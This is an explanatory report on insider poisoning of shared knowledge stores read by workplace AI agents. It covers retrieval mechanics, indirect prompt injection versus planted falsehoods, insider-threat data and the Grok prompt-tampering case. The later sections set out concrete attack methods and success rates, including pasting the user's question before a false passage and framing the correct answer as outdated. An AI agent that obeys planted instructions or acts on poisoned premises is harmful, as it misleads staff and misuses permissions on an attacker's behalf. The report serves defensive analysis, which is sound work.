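# How insiders with write access can manipulate an organization's AI agents through shared knowledge stores

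## How AI agents read shared stores, and who can write to them

Many organizations connect AI assistants and agents to internal records such as the wiki, document drive, code repositories, customer database and chat channels. An assistant combines a large language model, which produces text, with ordinary software that fetches company material and passes it to the model. An agent can also act, for example by closing a ticket, posting a message or changing code. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, processes the output (for instance by running a function the model selected) and feeds the results into the next prompt.

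Employees write most of these records for other employees. Once an agent reads them too, anyone who can edit a page has some influence over what the agent tells everyone else and what it does on their behalf. An employee with a grudge, or a thief with an employee's password, can use that influence without breaking into the model. In *ConfusedPilot*, a study of planted documents in Microsoft's workplace assistant, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) criticized vendors for concentrating on attackers outside the company and neglecting those inside it.

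A *shared store* is any collection that several people or agents write to and that AI agents read. An *entry* is one item in it, such as a wiki page, a file, a database record or a memory that an agent saved. A *poisoned entry* is one that somebody wrote or edited to make an agent give a wrong answer or take a wrong action.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose Maria, who works in customer support, asks the company's assistant how large a refund she may approve without a manager. The answer, 200 euros, is on an internal wiki page. The model's training data did not include that page, so the model cannot answer correctly from its training alone. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds the entries relevant to a question and gives them to the model together with the question.

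Before Maria types anything, indexing software splits each entry into chunks, often a few paragraphs long, and runs each chunk through an embedding model. The model converts text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. "Refund ceiling" and "maximum reimbursement" have nearby vectors although they share no word. The software stores the vectors in an index.

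When Maria asks her question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector *q*. The software compares *q* with the vector *c* of each chunk, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| |*c*|). It keeps the few chunks with the highest scores and pastes their text into the prompt beside her question. The model writes its answer from this combined text, which Maria does not normally see. If the assistant is an agent, the model may select a tool instead, such as the one that issues refunds.

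Microsoft documents a commercial version of this process for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which builds an organization-wide index from the text files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage product. Copilot combines vector search with keyword matching and signals about the user's close colleagues. Administrators can exclude a site from the index but cannot turn the indexing off. If two or more people can open a site, its new files are added to the index once a day, but changes to files already in the index are added immediately. An insider who alters one figure on an established page therefore waits less than one who uploads a fake page, and the altered page keeps its familiar title and location.

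*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path into six stages: sources, indexing, retrieval, prompt assembly, generation, and response delivery. An insider who edits a page acts at the first stage. In 42 of the 64 attack papers surveyed, the attack works mainly by poisoning content before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on the integrity of the store itself. Defence research overwhelmingly addresses the later stages, when the poisoned entry is already in the store. These paper counts are a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is in practice.

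### Ways in that skip the similarity search

An agent can also query a database directly. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that query a database of a company's code, with its functions, packages and the links between them. The agents reach it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The database returns exactly the records that meet the query's conditions, without using embeddings or rankings, so an attacker doesn't need to make an entry resemble the question.

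Coding agents treat *instruction files* as standing directions. These files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, are kept at the top level of a code repository and describe how to build, test and change the code. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found at least one of the two in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active repositories on GitHub, and in 59.6% of those with the most stars. Nearly all of these files contain rules. A defence that tells models to ignore commands in files is hard to apply to them, because their purpose is to give commands.

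Shared memory is the newest route. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a system in use at the software company SAP. A developer's coding assistant writes a lesson into a local notes file. A script detects the change and asks the developer for permission to share the lesson. If the developer agrees, a chain of agents rewrites it as a question and answer, scans it for secrets and unsafe code, compares it with existing memories and saves it. Other people's assistants can then retrieve it as they work. By July 22, 2026, the system had turned 900 contributions from selected teams into 1,144 memories. Its designers acknowledge that one corrupted memory can influence many future agents, and that an incorrect memory may pass the checks if nothing about it looks suspicious.

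### Permission to read and permission to write

The standard safeguard keeps Maria's assistant from showing her the payroll file, which she should not see. Microsoft says that Copilot's access to data always follows the signed-in user's permissions, and its user guide likewise limits Copilot to work content that the user is already authorized to see. The rule depends only on the reader, so it does not take into account who last edited the refund page.

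Stores do control who can write, but separately and for a different purpose. In Confluence, a widely used company wiki, each section's administrator grants separate permissions to view, add, edit and delete content. Atlassian's *Confluence permissions structure* explains that individual pages are open to viewing and editing by default, because Atlassian thinks the product works best when everyone can participate, and that a full history lets people see who changed what and reverse it. This is sensible when people read the page itself and can check its history if a figure looks strange, but Maria, who reads an answer in a chat window, may never open the page.

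When a manager gives Dan, a contractor, permission to edit the support wiki, she intends to let him fix typos and update procedures. She has probably not considered whether he should be able to set the refund limit that an assistant will quote to the whole department, or that an agent will apply on its own. The wiki has a single permission for all of this. Even if every check on whether Maria may read the page works perfectly, nothing checks whether Dan should be able to influence the answer she gets.

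Stricter rules about reading do not stop insiders from poisoning a shared store. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose that any content a model uses in training, retrieval or generation must carry explicit authorization for every user in the interaction. This protects strongly against leaks, but a poisoned page that the whole company may read still meets the requirement. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, notes that companies commonly assign read and write permissions by role, yet someone in a low-level role can still plant instructions in an unclassified document and wait for the model to retrieve it.

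The missing rule would specify which decisions each source may affect. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must send something to a partner company. A trusted directory lists Alice as the permitted contact, and a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task, but the directory only helps the agent make a choice it already has permission to make, while following the document would add a recipient. One way to record such differences in the store is to give each entry an integrity level, a label for how far it may be relied on.

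### What the attacker can and cannot do

Here, *insider* means a person with legitimate access to the organization's systems, or an outsider using that person's account. A malicious employee, someone using a careless contractor's stolen login, and a bribed wiki administrator are all insiders. They look alike in the logs, and each is an *authenticated writer*, someone whose identity and permission to write both pass the system's checks.

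This attacker can create, edit and delete entries in any store the account can reach. Deleting the correct page leaves no correct version to compete with a false one. The attacker cannot change the model, the agent's code, its tool definitions or the system prompt, which is the text the developer puts before every conversation. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues assume almost exactly these powers. RoyChowdhury and colleagues also rule out typing directly into the victim's prompt, gaining extra permissions and compromising the operating system. Their attacker only stores a document where others can find it.

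An organization's official list of roles may not show everyone who has write access. In the code database that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues examined, the agents' tools connected through a shared session with no check on individual users, so any authenticated session could change records. A company with this setup may have far more potential attackers than people whose job is to maintain the data.

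Editing a shared store differs from training-data poisoning, the older and better-known attack in which someone corrupts the examples a model learns from. NIST separates the two by the attacker's powers. "Training data control" means inserting or altering training examples, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. "Resource control" means modifying documents or web pages that the system reads while it runs, which leaves the weights unchanged. The insider needs only resource control. RoyChowdhury and colleagues consider such attacks easier to mount and harder to trace than training-data poisoning. They are plainly easier to mount, because a saved edit can take effect without a training run. Whether they are harder to trace depends on the store, since a wiki with a complete change history may well be easier to search than a training set of scraped web pages.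 The distinction also blurs where a company fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on its own documents, because Dan's edit could then change the weights too.

### The confused deputy

The agent that reads Dan's page can issue refunds, although Dan cannot. This difference in permissions is an old problem in computer security. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at the time-sharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

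The compiler had permission to write to that file and used it on behalf of a user who had no such permission. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the system and the user, with no way to indicate which it was using. A *confused deputy* is a program that has more permissions than an attacker and is tricked into using them for the attacker's ends. If Dan writes a line on the refund page that leads the agent to pay a friend, the agent is in the compiler's position and the refund tool corresponds to the billing file.

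Hardy's solution was to give the compiler a token for each file that both identified the file and granted access to it, so that the two authorities could never mix. This kind of fix is hard to apply to language models, which David C calls "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A database can keep commands and data strictly apart, but a model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the developer's instructions and a paragraph from the wiki. He therefore advises limiting what the surrounding system can do, and passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. The rule is easy to apply to an email from a stranger but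 much harder to apply to a wiki, where one answer may draw on five pages with thirty editors between them, and where an agent that reads anything Dan can edit would have to give up the refund tool.

### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

Dan has two ways to abuse the refund page. One is to add text addressed to the model, telling it to approve every request from a certain customer. This is a *planted instruction*, text in an entry that the model obeys as a command. The technical name is indirect prompt injection. It is prompt injection because the text competes with the developer's instructions, and indirect because the attacker never talks to the model. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it.

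Dan can instead change 200 euros to 2,000. This is a *planted falsehood*, a false statement that contains no command and that the model accepts as fact. The assistant reports the page accurately and Maria overpays. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues describe the agent as receiving "false facts, not false instructions". In their formal definition, *G* is the contents of the database, *T* is the tool that queries it and *A* is the agent. The attacker changes *G* into *G′* so that *A*(*T*(*G′*)) differs from *A*(*T*(*G*)), while the agent's reasoning over *G′* remains internally consistent. The error is entirely in the premise, so there is no faulty step to find in the reasoning.

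Current models are vulnerable to this. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, asked 19 models for the status of a support ticket in a simulated company. The ticketing system recorded the ticket as solved, but planted messages in two Slack channels claimed that it had been reopened. Sixteen of the models reported it as open, in 47 of 57 runs. The request told the agents to check those channels, which makes the mistake more forgivable, but the ticket's own history showed no reopening, as Claude Opus 5.5 noticed. In another task, a customer's comment claims that the company has already approved a 20% credit. In a paired version, staff really did approve the credit, and the agent should report it. The agent can tell the two versions apart only by checking the company's own record on a linked issue.

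Software that looks for suspicious text is much better at catching planted instructions than planted false information. The detector in *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) caught every injected instruction in its test but none of the passages in which the attacker had only swapped one name or fact for another. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports a similar failure on PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack that inserts false passages, such as one giving the wrong number of episodes in a television season. Training the detector to recognize injected instructions lowered its catch rate on these passages from 14.3% to 0.7%.

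Limits on permissions also do less against falsehoods than against planted instructions. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) discusses an agent told to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it is not. The agent is supposed to base this choice on the page. An attacker who controls such a premise can steer the agent between two actions it already has permission to take, without exceeding anyone's authority. The confused deputy is therefore a good model of Dan's planted instruction but only a partial model of his false refund limit.

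Some entries combine a false statement with a command. For example, Sadon and colleagues planted a claim on a Confluence page that a customer's open tickets are on hold and must not be counted. Authors also differ on what counts as injection. NIST lists knowledge-base poisoning, with PoisonedRAG as its example, under indirect prompt injection. A success or detection rate for "injection" may therefore cover only commands in one study but include false statements in another.

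## What insider-threat research and past incidents show

In 2001, the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, began collecting real cases of insiders in positions like that of Dan, our invented contractor. The collection held more than 3,000 cases by the time the seventh edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* was written (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021). The guide defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access, including former employees whose passwords still work and people who cause harm by accident.

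### Sabotage, fraud, espionage and stolen accounts

Carnegie Mellon University (2006) defines sabotage as acting with intent to harm a particular person or the organization, including its data, systems and daily business. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined such attacks on American banks, utilities and other critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Best Practices Defending Against Insider Attacks* (2005) reports that there were 49. In 62% of them the attacker had planned ahead, and the usual trigger was an event at work. Most of the attackers were former employees who wanted revenge, at least in part, and had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired.

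One insider was a system administrator at a defence manufacturer, angry about his shrinking role. He moved the software that ran production onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company fired him, a logic bomb (hidden code that runs later) deleted the last copy of the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

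Fraud, which means obtaining property or services from the organization by deception, seems to attract a different sort of insider. *Inside the World of Insider Threats, Part I*, a blog post by the security vendor Varonis and so a weak source, cites a CERT finding that lower-level, non-technical employees committed most of it. The Software Engineering Institute's CERT training course *Insider Threat Overview* (2017) describes employees who issued fraudulent driving licences, some for $250 to $500 each. They made false records that other people would trust, much as Dan does when he changes the refund limit.

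Spies and thieves of trade secrets mostly want to take information out, and their methods are simple. In the cases Gardner and colleagues charted, the most common method was email (141 incidents), followed by removable drives (90) and paper (80). In the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, Verizon's yearly survey of security incidents, Hylender, Langlois and colleagues (2026) describe a newer group of insiders, North Korean IT workers who use stolen identities to get remote jobs, often as programmers. They roughly estimate that these workers number in the low thousands. Most of the activity they found was aimed at collecting salaries, and they could not substantiate suggestions that the workers also help state hackers get in. Even so, such a worker has authenticated write access to every store the job requires.

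The warning signs in the CERT cases are largely about people and their jobs. Dismissal was the most common source of stress (375 incidents), followed by resignation (245) and a change of position (55). The most frequent behaviours that might have worried an employer were going to work for a competitor (89), open discontent (57) and suspicious foreign travel (55). An outsider with a stolen password is harder to spot from behaviour at work, because the account's real owner may be content.

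These figures explain why companies take such care to close accounts when people leave. Closing accounts only partly protects a shared store, because a page that Dan alters in his last two weeks stays altered after he leaves. The edit is also hard to notice at the time. Dawn Cappelli of CERT told eWeek that technology alone cannot catch a malicious administrator, who uses authorized access to do what administrators do every day. A malicious wiki editor is hard to catch for the same reason, since changing pages is a normal part of the role.

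### How often it happens

Nobody has a good count of insiders who alter records, and the main datasets each miss them for a different reason.

CERT's collection includes only cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. It is useful for studying how attacks unfold, but it cannot show how common they are because it omits insiders who were never caught, sued or prosecuted. Keeney and colleagues list minor damage, weak evidence and fear of publicity as reasons companies keep quiet. One CERT figure is still directly relevant to shared stores. The most common method of sabotage was modifying critical data, with 135 incidents, compared with 91 for deleting it. The published chart does not distinguish changes to a price list from changes to a configuration file, so we cannot tell how many of the 135 resemble Dan's edit.

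Surveys cover companies that never went to court. In the series that the Software Engineering Institute reproduces, the share of respondents whose organization had an insider incident ranged from a high of 55% in 2006 to a low of 34% in 2016. These surveys include accidental leaks and miss incidents that respondents didn't know about.

Verizon's dataset is the largest recent one, with more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Hylender and colleagues found internal actors in 12% of them, down from 18% a year earlier, and many of those people had made a mistake. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for 766 breaches, or about 3.4%. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) gives the share of misuse as 8% in the 2024 edition, 7% in 2025 and 3% in 2026. The fall may be partly an artefact, because Verizon's contributors changed and its team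 collected far more data in bulk on extortion campaigns, which adds outsiders' attacks to the total and shrinks every other share.

Motives in the Verizon data differ sharply from those in the sabotage study. Convenience was a motive in 60% of misuse breaches, as when someone emails company files to a personal account to work at home. Money was a motive in 33%, and espionage and grudges in 4% each. The motives differ mostly because the two sources selected different cases. Keeney and colleagues set out to find sabotage, while Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if it discloses data to someone unauthorized. Dan's false refund limit discloses nothing, so Verizon would call it an "incident", like the 375 other misuse cases that had no confirmed disclosure. Verizon does not say how many of those cases involved altered records.

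The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) reports much higher numbers. The 354 organizations in the study averaged 6.3 incidents with malicious insiders, 5.3 with stolen credentials and 13.8 with careless staff. They took an average of 67 days to contain an incident. The researchers interviewed only organizations that had suffered a material insider event, so the averages don't measure how common such events are among companies in general. DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, sponsored the study.

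The sources also define insiders differently. Verizon classes former employees as external actors, while CERT counts them as insiders. Ponemon counts outsiders who use an employee's stolen login as insiders, but Verizon would normally class them as external. Any single percentage for "the insider threat" therefore depends on the definition used, which people quoting the figure often don't notice.

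### The Grok prompt changes

The best-documented case of tampering with text that an AI system reads happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers users on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service.

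Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer on the same subject. In an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), she said the replies were so alike that someone must have hard-coded them and made a mistake that caused them to appear far too often. If she is right, that mistake exposed the change. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

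xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, said that the change violated company policy and that whoever made it had circumvented the existing review process for prompts. The company announced three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team working around the clock. The statement did not say who had made the change or how they had avoided review. The AP attributed it to an employee, and the promised checks on employees point the same way. Grok also blamed a "rogue employee" when users asked, but a chatbot has no knowledge of its maker's internal investigation, so its answer is worthless as evidence.

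Three months earlier, in February 2025, a similar change to the prompt had told Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that xAI described this person as a former OpenAI employee. The Decoder doubts the company's account. Both changes suited Musk's public views, and Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed milder even after xAI removed the February instruction, which suggests that the company had other ways of steering them. Outsiders cannot tell whether these were rogue acts. But by xAI's own account, one employee changed what Grok told the public in February, and someone got past review again in May.

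A prompt file resembles a shared store in that both contain editable text that changes a model's answers. But the system prompt accompanies every question, whereas the software must first retrieve a wiki page, which may arrive alongside others that contradict it. Far fewer people can normally edit a prompt. The Grok case is good evidence that people inside a company do tamper with such text and that a review process can fail to stop them, but it provides little evidence about how well a poisoned wiki page would work.

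### Insiders who altered code and records

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, alleges that an intern tampered with a model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024). The company dismissed him in August and sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Insurance Journal (2024) names him as Tian Keyu and reports that such a large claim against an intern is unusual.

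The former ByteDance intern accused of sabotaging an AI project denied wrongdoing and blamed another intern, Marketing-Interactive reports. Rumours put the damage at tens of millions of dollars and more than 8,000 graphics processors. ByteDance called those figures exaggerated, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. ByteDance says the interference did not affect its official projects.

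The Disney case is closer to a poisoned entry. After Disney fired Michael Scheuer, he got into its system for creating restaurant menus. 404 Media's *Fired Employee Allegedly Hacked Disney World's Menu System* reports that a federal complaint alleged he used passwords he still had from his job. He changed allergen information so that dishes falsely appeared safe for people with certain allergies, and replaced wine regions with the locations of recent mass shootings. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison and ordered him to pay $687,776.50, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Winter Garden Man Sentenced To 3 Years In Federal Prison* (2025).

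Disney found the altered menus before any reached a restaurant. According to WPTV's *Fired Disney employee gets 3 years in prison for hacking*, staff noticed the disruption because Scheuer had switched the menu fonts to Wingdings, which turns letters into symbols, and the menu system stopped working. Like the May change to Grok, the attack drew attention through its most conspicuous effect. A wrong allergen line on a normal-looking menu is much easier to miss than a page of symbols, and far more dangerous.

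Keeney and colleagues describe an older case in which a developer lost his job shortly before Christmas and used a former colleague's username and password to deface the company's website. The first investigation failed to identify him. Six weeks later he returned, reset every network password and replaced 4,000 pricing records with false figures. He served five months in prison.

Of these cases, only Grok's involved an AI system that read the altered text and passed the result on to other people. The ByteDance intern allegedly disrupted a model's training. Disney's system printed menus for people, and the bogus prices date from long before companies had AI assistants.

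These prosecutions, news reports and incident collections include no confirmed case of an insider poisoning a workplace assistant's shared store, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. The CERT charts date from 2021, before such assistants were common, and Verizon's breach count excludes silent edits by definition. A company that found a wrong figure on a wiki page might also correct it without ever learning that someone had put it there on purpose.

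### Do insiders have easier routes?

A malicious employee may have no need to mislead an AI agent, since the attempt could fail and more direct methods are available. The administrator at the defence manufacturer did enormous damage with a logic bomb, and the thieves in CERT's files could email documents to themselves.

The objection is largely right for administrators. They can already change nearly everything an agent can, so they gain little by going through it. Most of the saboteurs Keeney and colleagues studied had privileged access. But ordinary end users were involved in 54% of the misuse breaches for which Hylender and colleagues knew the person's role. Someone like Dan does gain by going through the agent, because it can issue refunds and he can't.

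A skilled outsider with a stolen junior account may do better to take over a key administrator account or system. Hylender and colleagues report that in 16% of organizations, such an intruder had at least an 80% chance of succeeding. The takeover usually involves exploiting a chain of badly set permissions, which takes technical knowledge that Dan probably lacks. A company can fix those permissions and still leave the wiki open to all.

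A poisoned entry can also reach more people than a lie told by email or in person, because everyone who asks the relevant question may get the false answer. Some of that reach doesn't depend on an agent, since a wrong refund limit would also mislead staff who read the wiki themselves, just as 4,000 bogus prices could mislead a sales team with no AI. But an agent can also pass the error to people who never open the page, and act on it without anyone reading anything. A single wiki entry is still unlikely to hurt the whole company at once, as destroying a critical server can.

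Neither route is anonymous. If the wiki keeps a history, it shows Dan's edit under his name, but he can say it was a mistake. Mistakes caused nearly 9% of the breaches in Verizon's data, more than twice the share caused by deliberate misuse. Those mistakes were leaks rather than wrong figures, but a manager who finds 2,000 euros where 200 should be will still reasonably suspect a typing error first. The overpayment appears in the records as Maria's or the agent's action.

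Either kind of attacker can also use a colleague's login to hide their identity, as the developer with the bogus prices did. Maxwell Schultz, a contractor who pleaded guilty in November 2025, did the same in an attack that caused more than $860,000 in losses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former contractor sent to federal prison for hacking employer's network*.

Changing one figure on a page takes a minute and no technical skill. Direct sabotage can be just as easy. Keeney and colleagues describe a city employee who missed a promotion to finance director and deleted files from two computers the day before the new director started. Deletion works immediately, whereas a poisoned entry has no effect until the software retrieves it for the right question, the model uses it and nobody checks the result. An angry administrator therefore has little reason to choose poisoning over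 deletion. A junior employee or contractor has much more reason to choose it if they want money, lack the permission to take it and can wait. Their opportunity grows as companies give agents powers that they withhold from junior staff.

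## How a poisoned entry gets retrieved and believed

Dan can save a false refund limit to the wiki in a minute. Before it can mislead Maria, the search software has to pick his text out of everything else in the store, and the model has to repeat his figure even if another page still gives the right one. Researchers have measured both steps, mostly with trivia from public sources and with attackers who know much less than an employee does.

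### Two conditions for success

The software passes the *k* chunks with the highest similarity scores to the model, where *k* is often five. Dan's chunk reaches the model only if it scores higher than the *k*-th highest-scoring honest chunk. A bigger store makes this harder only if it holds more chunks that match the question well.

For Dan's attack to work, the software must retrieve his chunk and the model must then give the answer he wants. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived these two requirements in *PoisonedRAG* and called them the retrieval condition and the generation condition. A text can easily meet one and fail the other. When they planted copies of questions from one dataset, the software retrieved every copy, because the best match for a question is the question itself, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. They also tried text optimized only to steer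 the model, but the software never retrieved it, and that attack worked 2% of the time.

The chance of success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(intended answer, given retrieval)

Suppose support staff ask the assistant 100 questions about refunds in a month. The software retrieves Dan's page, which gives an invented refund limit of 2,000 euros, for 60 of them, and the assistant quotes that limit in half of those cases. The result is 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 wrong answers, assuming that the assistant never gives the false limit without the poisoned page, which is reasonable for an invented figure. If Dan rewords the page so that it is retrieved for 90 questions, the number of wrong answers rises to 45. If he instead deletes a second page that gave the correct limit, and the assistant then quotes his figure in 90% of the cases where his page is retrieved, the number rises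 to 54. Doing both raises it to 81. If an agent also has to issue the payment, the total is multiplied by the chance that it does so.

A real experiment produced almost the same starting values. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that search the web and write reports. They simulated adding about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search-result text of a page the agents already tended to find. An agent called Co-STORM retrieved the altered text in 60.6% of runs, and its report mentioned the invented name in 50.6% of those, for an overall rate of 30.7%. No report mentioned the name unless the agent had retrieved the altered text.

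### PoisonedRAG and its five planted texts

The attacker in PoisonedRAG knows the exact question but cannot read the store or query the assistant. The attacker has GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words supporting a wrong answer, then checks that a model reading only this passage gives that answer. If it doesn't, the attacker asks for a new passage. On average, this took fewer than three attempts. To get the passage retrieved, the attacker pastes the question in front of it. In a stronger version, the attacker also knows the embedding model's parameters and uses them to tune the opening words.

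Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three public datasets and planted five such texts per question. The datasets were Natural Questions; HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from two articles; and MS MARCO, which draws on web pages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the basic attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. When they repeated the test on a store of 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, the basic attack succeeded on 95%, 100% and 94%, and the tuned version on 97%, 94% and 91%.

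The planted texts were retrieved for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers. Such an attack is harder to notice than the Grok and Disney changes because a false refund limit, for example, may affect only questions about refunds.

The success rates depend heavily on how many of the retrieved texts are planted. The software retrieved five texts per question and the attacker had planted five, so on Natural Questions 96% of the texts given to the model were false. They usually included several versions of the same claim, with little or nothing against it. When Zou and colleagues fixed the number of planted texts among the five retrieved, success on Natural Questions was 48% with one, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. With one planted text among four genuine ones, the attack succeeded 54% of the time on HotpotQA and 44% on MS MARCO. A single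 false text among genuine ones therefore works about half the time, even when the attacker knows the exact wording of the question.

The attack was also weaker against an agent that searched repeatedly and chose its own search terms, with rates of 72%, 58% and 52%. The attacker had pasted the user's question into the poisoned entry, and the agent's searches may have matched that text less closely than the original question did.

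### Later tests with one text and newer models

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) limited the attacker to a single document and tested eight models. It kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. This is a stricter test than the 2024 one, in which the assistant answered 30% of the Natural Questions items wrong even without an attack. The table gives the attack's success rates, in percent, for three OpenAI models on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, in that order.

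| What the planted text does | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the wrong answer (PoisonedRAG) | 33 / 44 / 25 | 55 / 66 / 40 | 46 / 46 / 30 |
| Uses instruction-style wording | 41 / 59 / 36 | 92 / 99 / 91 | 54 / 57 / 53 |
| Names the right answer and denies it (DenialRAG) | 55 / 61 / 41 | 69 / 77 / 62 | 44 / 44 / 31 |
| Presents the right answer as out of date (CorruptRAG) | 44 / 57 / 36 | 82 / 91 / 80 | 76 / 91 / 69 |

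GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable to all of these attacks than the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 resisted most of them better than GPT-5.2 did, but it still accepted most claims that the right answer was out of date. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can reject a false fact by comparing it with what it remembers, but it cannot tell from memory alone whether something has changed since its training. The weakness to claims of outdated information is the most worrying result for a company wiki, because people use wikis to record changes, such as an increase in the refund limit in June.

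Adding honest text did not always make attacks less successful. In the 2024 experiments, retrieving 50 texts, five of them planted, cut the attack success rate on HotpotQA to 41%. But when Zhurekbay and colleagues tested two small models with one planted text among up to 19 honest ones, the rate stayed between 83% and 93%. Their planted texts included an explanation of why other sources disagree, which may be why the honest majority had so little effect.

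All these rates use a crude scoring rule that counts the attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appears anywhere in the reply. An assistant that writes "one page says 24 episodes, but the correct number is 23" would count as fooled. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the attack on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and had a second model judge whether each reply endorsed the wrong answer. With one planted text, 60 of 100 HotpotQA replies contained the wrong answer, but only 35 clearly endorsed it and 9 were uncertain. On Natural Questions, 64 replies contained the wrong answer and 42 clearly endorsed it.

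The product formula also has a problem on HotpotQA. In their data, at least 13 of 100 replies contained the attacker's wrong answer when nobody had planted anything, so some apparent successes are accidental. The rates in the table are probably too high for both reasons, particularly for texts that mention both answers. The rule matters less when all five texts are false. When Zou and colleagues checked replies by hand, the rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 92%.

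Two other replications found lower success rates than the early work. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports success of 47% to 48% on MS MARCO and 73% to 86% on HotpotQA with three small open models, compared with 91% and 99%, respectively, for PaLM 2 in 2024. On MS MARCO, part of the drop came from retrieval, as the score for finding the planted texts fell from 0.89 to 0.71. On HotpotQA, retrieval was almost perfect, so the models must have followed the planted texts less often. At least a third of the MS MARCO replies were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted. An attack can therefore fail to produce the attacker's answer and still leave the user with a bad one, although some of those questions may have been too hard for the models anyway.

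There is less evidence on store size. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports that J. Lin reproduced PoisonedRAG and found that the attack succeeded less often as the store grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. This seems to conflict with the 21-million-passage test, but the two results would be consistent if Lin's added documents closely matched the questions, because they would then have raised the score a planted text needed to be retrieved.

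### When the attacker does not know the questions

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *POISONCRAFT*, tested an attack by someone who does not know what users will ask. The attacker wants the assistant to answer correctly while recommending the attacker's web address. Each planted text combines a passage urging the model to give the address, ten words common in sample questions, and a string of characters chosen by a program to raise the similarity score.

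With GPT-4o-mini and five texts retrieved per question, the system retrieved at least one planted text for 37.7% of Natural Questions items, and the attack succeeded on 31.9%. The attack therefore worked about 85% of the time when a planted text was retrieved (31.9/37.7), so retrieval was the main obstacle. On HotpotQA, where the questions resemble one another, the retrieval rate was 97.6% and the attack success rate was 96.4%.

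Shao and colleagues also adapted PoisonedRAG to the same aim, but gave it sample questions instead of the real ones. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned its texts for only 5.5% of items, and fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded. These results are only loosely comparable with the original 97% because the attacker's goal is different, but the sharp drop in retrieval shows how much the original attack depended on knowing the question.

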